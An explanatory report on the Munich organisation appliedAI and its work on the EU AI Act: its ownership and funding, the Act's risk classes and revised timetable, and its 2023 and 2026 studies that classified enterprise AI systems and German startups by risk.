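# appliedAI's work on implementing the EU AI Act

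## What appliedAI is and what the AI Act asks of companies

appliedAI is an organisation in Munich that helps companies use artificial intelligence. It consists of a consulting company, appliedAI Initiative GmbH (the Initiative), and that company's non-profit subsidiary, appliedAI Institute for Europe gGmbH (the Institute). Much of its work since 2023 concerns the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which came into force on 1 August 2024 and which EU lawmakers amended in 2026. appliedAI has tried to find out how ordinary business software fares under that law, first in a 2023 study of 106 AI systems in companies and then in a 2026 study of 628 German AI startups. It also trains firms to comply, and it lobbies on the rules.

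### Origins and ownership

Andreas Liebl started appliedAI in 2017 as a division of UnternehmerTUM, the innovation centre linked to the Technical University of Munich. It launched publicly on 11 April 2018 with 26 partners, including Google, NVIDIA, Allianz, SAP and Siemens. UnternehmerTUM (2018) described it as an "open, non-profit and neutral platform" where startups, established firms and technology suppliers could pool their knowledge. NVIDIA contributed expertise and hardware to a laboratory in Garching, outside Munich.

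In June 2022, UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH transferred the appliedAI division to a new company, the Initiative. It owns half of the Initiative, and IPAI Management GmbH owns the other half, according to the audited accounts in REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses und des Lageberichts*. IPAI, the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence, is an AI campus in Heilbronn, in the neighbouring state of Baden-Württemberg. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, the charity of the man who built the retail group that owns Lidl and Kaufland, is so closely involved that *AppliedAI celebrates five years of existence* (Bruckschlögl, 2022) describes the joint venture as one between the foundation and UnternehmerTUM.

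The Institute was founded the same summer, with articles of association dated 13 June 2022, and the Initiative owns all of it. (A City of Munich page, *Munich: A thriving hub for AI startups*, gives the Institute's founding year as 2017, apparently confusing it with its parent.) appliedAI thus began as a non-profit platform and is now a commercial consultancy that owns a charity.

### Who pays, and what follows from it

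Clients and corporate partners pay for most of the Initiative. Its revenue rose 15 per cent to €10.1 million in 2025, mainly because of client projects. It still lost €2.9 million, compared with €8.8 million in 2024, and cut its personnel costs by almost a third. Management expected roughly to break even in 2026. Grants, mainly from programmes of the state of Bavaria, added €0.92 million. In its entry in Germany's register of lobbyists, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the company declared a much larger sum from Bavaria for 2025, about €3.6 million, all for KI Transfer Plus, a scheme that helps mid-sized firms adopt AI. The entry may also include payments for earlier years, but the accounts do not show whether it does.

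The Institute depends on donations, which came to €5.5 million in 2025, alongside €1.1 million in programme money, according to its auditors' report, REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses*. The programme money matches a grant from the Bavarian digital ministry for the Bayerischer KI-Innovationsbeschleuniger ("Bavarian AI innovation accelerator"). The Institute's entry in the Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists one large donor, the IPAI Foundation, and attributes the whole €6.6 million to it, so adding the Bavarian grant to that figure would count the grant twice. A year earlier, the donor was the KI-Stiftung Heilbronn, an AI foundation in the same city as IPAI, which gave about €5.5 million, and the Institute reported no public grants above €10,000, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025).

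The two bodies are legally separate but share a managing director, Liebl, who has run the Institute alone since Frauke Goll left on 1 April 2026. The Initiative also sells the Institute personnel administration, finance, events, marketing and some strategy work. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Legal notice*, in a version from when Goll was still in office, listed Reinhold Geilsdörfer as a member of the Institute's advisory board. Startbase's *AI between new beginnings and aspirations* identifies him as chairman of the Dieter Schwarz Foundation's management board.

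appliedAI's *Trusted AI Technology from Germany for Europe* gives the Initiative's purpose as "Advancing Europe's industry to compete in the age of AI". The appliedAI Institute for Europe has narrower goals that bear directly on the AI Act. Its staff wrote in *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* that they want to foster trustworthy AI and reduce the time and money that startups, smaller firms and public bodies spend on compliance. The Institute's articles of association also include helping with AI Act compliance.

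appliedAI also has a commercial interest in the Act. In the management report for 2025, the Initiative's directors listed the Act's phased introduction among the reasons AI consulting in Germany grew by about 19 per cent, while the overall consulting market grew by 0.5 per cent. They also described "Responsible AI", which includes regulatory compliance, as a growth area for the company. A law that firms find hard to apply creates work for consultancies. But the clients bear the cost of the law, and the Institute argues for a lighter burden on firms like them.

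appliedAI therefore has conflicting interests in how strict the AI Act should be. But both interests are served if many systems turn out to be high-risk, or impossible to classify with confidence, because that result helps to sell advice and also supports the case for relief. This does not make appliedAI's numbers wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how its reviewers arrived at them. There is also some evidence of independence, since the Institute has pressed the makers of large AI models to disclose more to the firms that build on them, which is unlikely to suit Google, one of the partners of 2018.

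### Its place in German industry

appliedAI calls itself Europe's largest initiative for applying trustworthy AI, a description that is hard to test. Other claims are easier. On its own web pages appliedAI gives its staff as "120+", "more than 100" and "90+". The audited averages for 2025 are 83 employees at the Initiative and 35 at the Institute, 118 together, so the highest figure fits only if it covers both. appliedAI also says that it has trained more than 40,000 people since 2017. Liebl gave the same number in November 2022, as Bruckschlögl reported at the time, so the figure is at least four years old.

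Its partners are large German industrial firms. appliedAI's undated press release *Vom KI Hype in die Realität* lists Infineon, Linde, Zeiss, Miele, Telekom, the utility EnBW and the engine maker MTU Aero Engines as members for several years, but the list may be out of date. The programme is still running. appliedAI assesses how far a firm has got with AI, compares it with others in the network and draws up a twelve-month plan. Partners also meet at roundtables, including one in November 2026 on securing enterprise AI systems.

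The Institute's best-known product is probably its yearly survey, the German AI Startup Landscape. For one earlier edition, the Institute and its sponsors, among them Deutsche Telekom, NVIDIA, Intel and eleven venture capital firms, examined more than 1,000 companies. They kept those that had their headquarters in Germany, were founded in 2014 or later and had a business model based mainly on AI. More than 680 qualified, up from 508 the year before, with 209 in Berlin and 136 in Munich. Startups can apply to be included, and HealthCapital's *AI Startup Landscape 2026* carried the call for applications to the latest edition. The survey gives the Institute unusually good access to young AI companies, but firms that want publicity are more likely to apply.

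The Institute does nearly all of appliedAI's political work. For 2025 it declared lobbying costs of between €100,001 and €110,000 and one full-time post, compared with less than €10,000 and a twentieth of a post at the Initiative. The AI Act is the only legislation it lists. It sent two papers to members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, in March 2025, and a third to parliamentary groups and four federal ministries that July. The Institute also reports taking part in political advisory bodies, but doesn't name them. It is known to have taken part in the working groups that helped draft the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary code for companies such as OpenAI and Google.

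### Roles and risk classes

Under the AI Act, a company first needs to know its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A software house that sells a tool for sorting job applications is a provider, and the employer that buys the tool is a deployer. A firm that builds such a tool for its own recruiters is both. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties.

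Next comes the system's risk class. The European Commission's *AI Act* distinguishes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The AI Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- **High risk.** These systems are legal, but only under strict requirements. Examples are software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides on credit.
- **Limited risk.** Here the main duty is openness under Article 50: people must be able to know that they are talking to a machine, or that certain content comes from AI.
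- **Minimal or no risk.** Systems such as spam filters carry no specific duties under the risk rules.

The classes overlap a little. A high-risk system that talks to people has to meet the transparency obligations as well.

Article 6 classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Commission gives examples such as AI in a surgical robot. In the second case, the system has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which fall in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure, essential services and law enforcement. Such a system is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3),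 which covers, for instance, systems that only perform a narrow procedural task.

Companies start by classifying their AI system, because nearly all their other obligations depend on its risk class. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible and run a quality management system. It must also complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. If a company concludes that its system is minimal-risk, none of these obligations apply.

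An AI system's risk class usually depends much more on its intended purpose than on its technology. A language model that ranks incoming text may be minimal-risk when it sorts repair requests and high-risk when it sorts job applicants. No authority classifies systems in advance for ordinary companies, so they have to do it themselves. A company that sets the risk class too high pays for compliance work the law doesn't require, while setting it too low can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

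The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from this scheme, based on their capabilities. These models serve many tasks and include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their makers must document the models, adopt a copyright policy and pass information to downstream providers, the companies that build their own systems on top of the models. Makers of the most capable models have extra safety and security duties. A downstream provider must classify its own product, and it may also need facts about the underlying model that only the maker has.

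### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and the 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus), changed the dates of several stages. The current dates below come from the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service last updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Date now in force | Original date |
|---|---|---|
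| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | the same |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | the same |
| Transparency obligations in general | 2 August 2026 | the same |
| Marking of AI-made content by certain systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ninth prohibition (AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material) | 2 December 2026 | none; added in 2026 |
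| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The last two rows matter most for most companies. Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, got sixteen more months to comply, and makers of regulated products got another year. The Institute had also asked for a postponement, as *Position on Digital Omnibus* explained that March (Klein, Niemeyer and Deo, 2026).

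Lawmakers gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, the company has to work out for itself what adequate data quality means, for example. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation that month.

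Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine them only a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports. No harmonised standard exists for these models either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. Instead, it points model makers to the Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the code is a practical way to show compliance, but it does not bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

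## How the 2023 study classified 106 enterprise AI systems

In early 2023, EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, so companies could only guess from the drafts which risk class their systems would be in. Andreas Liebl and Till Klein reviewed 106 AI systems already in use to find out how hard this was, and reported the results in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). Klein headed appliedAI's work on trustworthy AI and had earlier held regulatory jobs in medical devices and drones. appliedAI published the study with the Bavarian digital ministry on 27 March 2023. In her foreword, the Bavarian digital minister, Judith Gerlach, called some of the results "alarming".

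### From descriptions to risk classes

The reviewers worked from written descriptions in a public online library and did not examine the systems themselves. appliedAI had built the library with money from Germany's federal economics ministry. Each entry described a company's situation, the business problem, the AI system and how people used it, with links to background material. Many entries resemble suppliers' success stories. Liebl and Klein said the examples were randomly chosen from public sources, but they described no sampling procedure. appliedAI had first collected the cases without the AI Act in mind, so it is unlikely to have picked them for being risky.

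The systems came from ten business functions, such as purchasing, marketing and human resources, with 8 to 14 systems in each. Nearly every firm has these functions, so Liebl thought the results would matter to millions of companies.

A working group of appliedAI and several partner companies had turned the draft law into four questions. The reviewers put them to each system in this order:

1. Is it an AI system as the law defines the term?
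2. If so, does the law apply to it?
3. If so, does the law prohibit it? The reviewers looked for harmful manipulation, social scoring and real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement.
4. If not, is it high-risk, through either Annex III or the product laws? (The drafts listed those laws in Annex II, which is now Annex I.)

The "low-risk" category had no criteria of its own and covered all remaining systems, including those with transparency obligations, which the study did not count separately. When the reviewers could not classify a system, they noted which wording had caused the doubt.

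The study classified the systems mainly under the Commission's proposal of April 2021. It also referred to Parliament's proposed amendments of April 2022 and the Council's position of November 2022, and sometimes noted that a later draft would change the result.

### What the reviewers found

The study classified 19 of the 106 systems as high-risk (18 per cent), 44 as low-risk (42 per cent) and one as possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40 per cent) were unclear. The high-risk share could therefore range from 18 per cent, if all the unclear systems were low-risk, to 58 per cent, if they were all high-risk. The Commission had estimated 5 to 15 per cent.

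| Business function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk | Possibly prohibited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Purchasing | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Research and development | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| IT and security | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
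| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Production | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Legal | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **19** | **42** | **44** | **1** | **106** |

Human resources and marketing systems were easy to classify. Annex III explicitly lists recruitment, promotion and the evaluation of staff, so nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk. It lists hardly anything that a marketing department does, and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk. In accounting and finance, the reviewers could not classify any of the systems as low-risk.

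The possibly prohibited system screened people at Oakland airport in California for weapons and used facial recognition to pick out those without permission to enter. The reviewers lacked the details to tell whether an exception applied. The ban on real-time biometric identification in public covers only law enforcement, so whether the system was prohibited also depends on whether airport security was doing law enforcement work.

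Four parts of the draft caused 35 of the 42 unclear cases: law enforcement (13), product safety (12), employment (5) and critical infrastructure (5). The other seven concerned courts, education and essential services. The law enforcement cases arose because finance and legal departments do many things that the law requires, such as checking payments for money laundering, and the reviewers were unsure whether that counted as working for the authorities.

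The range from 18 to 58 per cent also reflects two views of the unclear cases. In talks with Liebl and Klein, officials from the EU institutions thought that most of these systems could be low-risk. The 58 per cent figure is based on the assumption that cautious companies would treat any unclear system as high-risk, so it is better read as a forecast of how companies might behave than as an estimate of what the law required.

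### The Commission's draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission gave companies more guidance by publishing its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which interpret Article 6 and give examples of systems inside and outside the high-risk class. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation of the Act, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. In early December the draft still appeared to be the latest version.

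The draft answers one general question from the study, which is whether a provider may keep a system out of the high-risk class by restricting who uses it. The reviewers could not tell whether this was allowed for a tool that the consultancy Aprio used to find security weaknesses in its clients' networks, since some of those clients might run critical infrastructure. In the Commission's view, a provider may do this if the limits are concrete and consistent across manuals, contracts and advertising. A line in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes the excluded use.

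### A recipe chatbot and the word "tasks"

The reviewers could not rule out the high-risk class for KiM, a chatbot that the food brand MAGGI offered on WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. KiM chose from 2,500 recipes according to a user's ingredients, diet and available time, and it could explain kitchen tasks such as peeling a pineapple. Annex III covers AI that is meant to "allocate tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits or characteristics", and KiM learned people's preferences and then told them what to do.

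This was a very literal reading, since the phrase appears under the heading of employment and workers' management, and the reviewers noted that KiM seemed to be aimed at customers. Later in the study, Liebl and Klein wrote that a cooking chatbot for private use is probably not high-risk, because ignoring it harms nobody, but they still counted it among the 42 unclear cases.

The final Act keeps the phrase, and the Commission confirms that it concerns work. The draft guidelines extend it to freelancers and platform workers, but someone cooking dinner is neither, so KiM is not high-risk. It still has to meet the transparency obligations for chatbots, which the 2026 amendment did not postpone.

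The same phrase is harder to apply to real workplaces. Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, used AI to route calls to the agents who performed best on each type of query. Linde, an industrial gas supplier, used it to plan deliveries of gas cylinders based on pubs' ordering habits. In 2023 it was unclear whether the phrase covered either system. Liebl and Klein proposed that the law should define "task", and suggested asking whether the employer had told staff to follow the system and whether staff would face consequences if they didn't.

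The Commission looks mainly at the data used to allocate work. It treats allocation by performance ratings, punctuality or response times as high-risk, but not allocation by availability, location or a required licence. A tool like Swisscom's would probably be high-risk under this test, while Linde's would not, because it relied on the behaviour of pubs rather than drivers. The consequences of refusal also matter, so the draft excludes an app that suggests busy areas to couriers who can ignore it without penalty.

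### Fraud detection "on behalf of" the police

The outdoor retailer A.S. Adventure used software from Fraugster to detect fraudulent payments. Annex III covers AI used by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. The reviewers asked whether a company acts on behalf of the authorities when the law obliges it to look for crime. Their explanation referred to a financial institution's anti-money-laundering duties, although most of the description was about a retailer's payments.

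The final Act keeps the words "on behalf of". Recital 59, part of its explanatory preamble, excludes the administrative work of tax offices, customs and financial intelligence units from the law enforcement category, but does not settle whether a private firm's work falls within it.

In most cases, the Commission's draft settles whether a company is acting on behalf of an authority. A company does so if the authority has delegated work to it or asked for its support in specific cases. A company that acts voluntarily, or to meet its own legal duties, acts for itself. In the draft's example, an accounting firm's use of AI to detect money laundering is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading. The retailer's fraud checks are even more clearly outside that heading. The same reasoning should resolve most of the study's other doubts about law enforcement, including the one about an audit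 assistant at Deloitte.

Some classifications remain uncertain. A bank that runs its software on a particular customer at the request of the police may be acting on their behalf. A system that falls outside one high-risk category can also fall within another. An anti-money-laundering tool, for example, can be high-risk if the bank uses it to judge whether customers are creditworthy. Electrolux, the appliance maker, used AI to check its employees' expense claims. The reviewers worried about law enforcement, but the Commission counts obeying workplace rules as "behaviour", so a tool that tracked repeat offenders among the staff might be high-risk as employee monitoring.

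Liebl and Klein also asked whether "criminal offence" has a national or a European meaning. The Commission treats it as a concept of EU law and excludes administrative offences. It does not list the offences that count, but refers to rulings in which courts consider how national law labels an offence, what kind of offence it is and how severe the penalty can be.

### Cameras beside the railway

One of the three cases is still open. Cameras along a railway line photographed passing freight trains, and image-recognition software sorted any damage it found into seven types, with an accuracy of over 90 per cent. It then alerted the maintenance team. A missed crack could cause an accident, but the cameras were not part of the train. The reviewers could not say whether the software was a safety component, because they did not know where the product ends under the law. They had the same problem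 with a smartphone app that predicts when a lift needs repair.

The study called for clear definitions of "safety component" and of the system boundary. The final Act defines "safety component", and a component can meet that definition by performing a safety function. According to the Commission, detecting worn parts is a safety function if neglecting them could hurt someone. The railway software meets the safety-function part of the test.

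But the draft also requires a safety component to be part of the regulated product, or intended to be. It accepts software sold separately as an add-on or remote service, which helps the case for inclusion. However, its railway example is a system inside the train that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions. The draft does not specify whether trackside equipment is part of a train, or of the railway as a regulated system.

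The answer matters less to the maker of railway software than to the maker of a lift app. Railways fall under Section B of Annex I, where only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly and the usual duties for high-risk systems do not. Liebl and Klein had already noted this about the 2021 draft. Lifts are in Section A, so the full requirements would apply to a lift app if it were classified as high-risk.

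Some of the other product cases are easier to settle under the draft guidelines. General Motors used AI to design a lighter seat bracket, but the software never became part of the car, so it can hardly be one of its components. At Linde, AI adjusted a gas plant to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software could still be a safety component if its failure created a danger. Another question in the study was whether a backup system would change that. The Commission does not answer this directly, but it says that a failure must be more than a theoretical possibility and that the product's design matters, so an effective backup would presumably make a difference.

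### The Article 6(3) exemption

Since 2023 lawmakers have also added a way out of the high-risk class, which the 2021 draft did not have. A system with an Annex III use can escape if it does at least one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
- It improves finished human work, for example by flagging contradictions, without changing the outcome.
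- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and leaves any correction to a proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence a decision, and the Commission wants its conditions read narrowly. Software that ranks applicants, or labels documents as more or less useful, does more than a procedural task. Having a human approve the output does not by itself qualify a system for the exemption, and a provider cannot obtain it by splitting a product into harmless modules that together materially influence the decision.

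The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Much recruitment software therefore stays in the high-risk class, including a tool in the study that built personality profiles of job applicants from one-minute videos. The exemption also does not apply to the product safety route, so makers of lifts or medical devices cannot use it.

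The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. Under the draft guidelines, it must record which condition it relies on and why the system does no profiling, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### How reliable the classifications are

The reviewers did not always treat similar systems alike. They classed the Hawk:AI software that Danske Bank used to find suspicious transactions as high-risk because it assessed whether a crime had been committed. They did not ask whether the bank was acting on behalf of an authority, although that question was their only reason for calling the A.S. Adventure system unclear. Under the Commission's draft, neither is likely to count as a high-risk law enforcement system.

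Liebl and Klein did not report how many people reviewed each system or how often the reviewers agreed, so differences like this could be rare or common. They did urge the EU institutions to test how often their own staff agree. Lawyers and EU experts commented on the study before publication, but its text and figures don't always match. For example, the summary names legal departments among those with the most high-risk systems, but the reviewers found only one high-risk system there.

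Some of the clear results look doubtful too. The study gives reasons for five of its 19 high-risk systems. Apart from the Danske Bank software and the video-interview tool, they are these:

- **Voice recognition.** The entry seems to combine two cases, since it describes both a bank that identifies callers by voice and a search function for online shops. The final Act excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.
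- **Cyberattack detection at the Energy Saving Trust.** The reviewers assumed that this energy-efficiency organisation helped to generate and distribute electricity. Recital 55 now says that pure cybersecurity tools are not safety components of critical infrastructure.
- **Insolvency warnings for a lender.** The system was high-risk only if some of the borrowers were individuals. The Commission's draft leaves out tools that only monitor loans already granted.

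Of the five, only the video-interview tool clearly remains high-risk. The 18 per cent figure would not necessarily fall as sharply, because the authors chose these five as illustrations and nearly half of the 19 high-risk systems were in human resources, where the rules have changed less.

Liebl and Klein acknowledged that part of the uncertainty came from thin descriptions of the systems. IBM's training platform, for example, recommended courses based on employees' skills. The Commission would not count a tool as high-risk if it only gives feedback to people taking voluntary training, but would if its assessments count towards promotion. The study's description is not detailed enough to show which kind IBM's was. A company that built or bought such a system could find out, so classifying its own system might be easier than the 40 per cent of unclear cases suggests.

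The authors also warned that their sample is not representative of AI as a whole or of AI in European companies. It left out industry-specific uses, such as those in medicine, aviation and public administration, and some of the systems were in use only outside Europe. They said that changes to the draft law could alter their results and that they might have made mistakes.

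## How many AI systems are high-risk

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. It reasoned that a class meant for exceptional cases would have to be small, and did not count real systems. Lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. appliedAI has challenged the estimate since 2022, most recently with a study of 628 German startups.

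### What depends on the figure

The Commission used the range to estimate the law's cost. It expected a provider to spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on making an average high-risk system comply, compared with about €170,000 on developing it. It estimated a total of €100 million to €500 million for the whole EU in 2025. That total depends largely on the high-risk share, and would be about €3 billion if every AI application had to meet the same requirements.

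The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the total far higher, at more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the researchers who prepared the Commission's cost study, attributes that total to two errors. First, the think tank applied a 17 per cent surcharge to all AI spending, although the cost study assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would incur it. Second, the 17 per cent figure was right only for companies that met none of the requirements as part of their normal work.

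The Commission's figure per system leaves out the cost of a quality management system. CEPS estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this out because most companies making AI already had such a system. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but a young software firm may never have needed one.

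The share of high-risk systems also affects how many people the authorities need. The Commission expected supervision to take between 1 and 25 full-time posts in each member state. In March 2022 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote to the committees in charge to question the assumed share and ask for a substitute impact assessment (Voss 2022, *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*).

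### The 2022 survey

appliedAI and AI associations from six countries put the question to companies in late 2022. They surveyed 113 startups and 15 venture capital firms for the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which gave the high-risk share as 33 to 50 per cent. The startups classified themselves, each on the basis of its flagship product. A third were sure that theirs would be high-risk and another 15 per cent did not know, as Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023) reported, so the upper figure treats everyone in doubt as high-risk.

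The survey is better evidence of what startups feared than of what the law required. About a third of the startups were not familiar with the AI Act beforehand, and the text was still a draft. Startups worried about regulation also had more reason to take part. Of the 63 startups that estimated their compliance costs, half put them between €160,000 and €330,000. One French firm answered, "Not estimable. We are 4 and do not have a quality referent." Among the investors, 73 per cent expected the law to make European AI startups less competitive, and many said they would put more money into low-risk products.

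### The database of 641 systems

In September 2024 the appliedAI Institute for Europe published the *Risk Classification Database*, a free collection of classified examples that companies can compare with their own systems. Almost 3 in 10 of its 641 systems are high-risk and about 1 in 10 are unclear. The database combines the 106 systems from the Institute's 2023 study with 535 that a team at the university in Kaiserslautern had already classified.

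In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) started with 760 descriptions of German AI projects from a public online map, to which anyone could add an entry, and removed those that were empty, duplicated or too vague to assess. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar separately classified the remaining 535 systems under the 2021 draft, in batches of 50, and discussed their differences after each batch. They failed to agree on 21 systems. Of the other 514, they classed 160 (31 per cent) as high-risk, 39 as having only transparency obligations and 315 as low-risk.

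Medical devices made up 98 of the 160 high-risk systems. Of the other 416 systems, 62 were high-risk, or 15 per cent, the top of the Commission's range. This comparison slightly favours the Commission, because the 416 still include any low-risk medical software. Still, it shows how much the overall result depends on the number of medical projects that happened to be on the map. Hauer and colleagues warned that their data were not representative and concluded that there was no need to fear over-regulation, while appliedAI drew the opposite conclusion from its own, similar numbers.

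The share of unclear systems depends even more on method. It was 40 per cent in appliedAI's 2023 study and 4 per cent in the Kaiserslautern study. Liebl and Klein kept systems with little description in their sample and counted them as unclear, whereas the Kaiserslautern team deleted many of them before calculating percentages.

### How the Institute classified 628 startups

Both sets of classifications in the database predate the final Act. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's next study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, was published in 2026 with funding from the Bavarian digital ministry. It applied the law as adopted and used language models for most of the work.

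The Institute started with the 2024 edition of its AI Startup Landscape, which also accepts nominations from partners, mainly venture capital and technology firms. It removed companies that had closed, been sold or left Germany. According to the annex, it began with 687 startups and removed 69, but that leaves 618, not the reported 628. The 69 may be a typing error for 59, which would give 628.

An OpenAI model with web search then gathered information from each startup's website and wrote short descriptions of its AI products. This produced 2,451 use cases, or 3.9 per startup. The descriptions covered eight points, including the intended purpose, the users, the data and whether the system was critical to safety.

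Five language models, all since replaced by newer ones, classified each use case separately: ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinker and Mistral Large. The Institute's lawyers and AI experts had turned the Act into a long prompt, and each model had to choose one of seven labels and justify its choice. Each use case received the label with the most votes, or the lower-risk label in a tie.

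Three of the seven labels meant high-risk: one for Annex I, one for Annex III and one for high-risk systems that also had transparency obligations, so the high-risk vote could be split. If two models assigned Annex III, one assigned Annex I and two assigned low-risk, the tie rule would make the system low-risk, even though three of the five models classified it as high-risk. The Institute did not report how often this happened.

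Finally, two experienced reviewers checked the labels independently. A label stood if both accepted it. If either disagreed, they discussed the case and chose the class they found most reasonable. The annex is unclear about how many labels they checked. It refers in one place to a review of every classification and in another to "600-plus use cases", which would be about one per startup.

Each startup was then given the class of its riskiest use case:

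| Class | Startups | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency obligations only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| **Total classified** | **559** | **100%** |
| Not classifiable | 69 | excluded |

The reviewers found no prohibited systems. For the 69 startups they could not classify, the website usually lacked a decisive detail. One startup sold software for monitoring lithium-ion batteries. The software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a power grid or a regulated product. Another startup's software tracked people's movements in video for sports clubs and clinics, and the reviewers could not tell whether it could also identify those people.

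### Generative AI, sectors and funding

Startups that build generative AI were less often high-risk than the others. Of 111 such startups, 14 (13 per cent) were high-risk and 66 (59 per cent) had only transparency obligations. Of the other 448, 29 per cent were high-risk and 18 per cent had only transparency obligations. The Institute's later market survey found that the number of generative AI startups had grown by 130 per cent in a year. If that continues, more startups will have transparency obligations, but the high-risk share could fall.

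High-risk startups were most concentrated in healthcare, where many products are medical devices, and in transport, which includes autonomous driving. They were also common among startups that sell to every industry, such as makers of recruitment software. The Institute had sector data for only 369 startups. It listed products for companies' operations departments both among the uses with many high-risk systems and among those with a large low-risk share. These could both be true, because operations was the largest group. The mix of risk classes was similar across the five states with the most AI startups, which include Berlin and Bavaria.

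The Institute also compared how much money the startups had raised. The average was €8.7 million for those with transparency obligations, €7.2 million for high-risk startups and €5.7 million for low-risk ones. A few very well-funded firms pull these averages up, and the medians were €1.4 million to €2.4 million. The Institute concluded that investors were not yet taking compliance costs into account. However, it collected the data in July 2024, the month before the Act came into force, so the data show little about how investors have responded to the Act and do not confirm or refute what the venture capital firms said in 2022.

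Judging by the medians, the costs could be heavy. The Commission's cost study put the first-year cost for a company with 50 employees and one high-risk product at €216,000 to €319,000, or 9 to 22 per cent of the total funding a typical startup in the sample had raised. Many of these startups have fewer than 50 employees, though, and the Act allows small firms simpler documentation and lower fees, so their costs may differ.

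### What the error table shows

The appliedAI Institute for Europe compared the models' labels with the reviewers' final decisions and reported an accuracy of 89.6 per cent. The full comparison looks like this:

| Reviewers' decision | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency | Models: low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
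| **Total** | **197** | **142** | **220** | **559** |

The models marked 197 startups as high-risk, and the reviewers rejected 55 of those labels, or 28 per cent. Without human review, the high-risk share would have been 35 per cent instead of 25. The reviewers changed 58 labels in total and lowered the class in 57 of them, even though appliedAI has an interest in a high number of high-risk systems.

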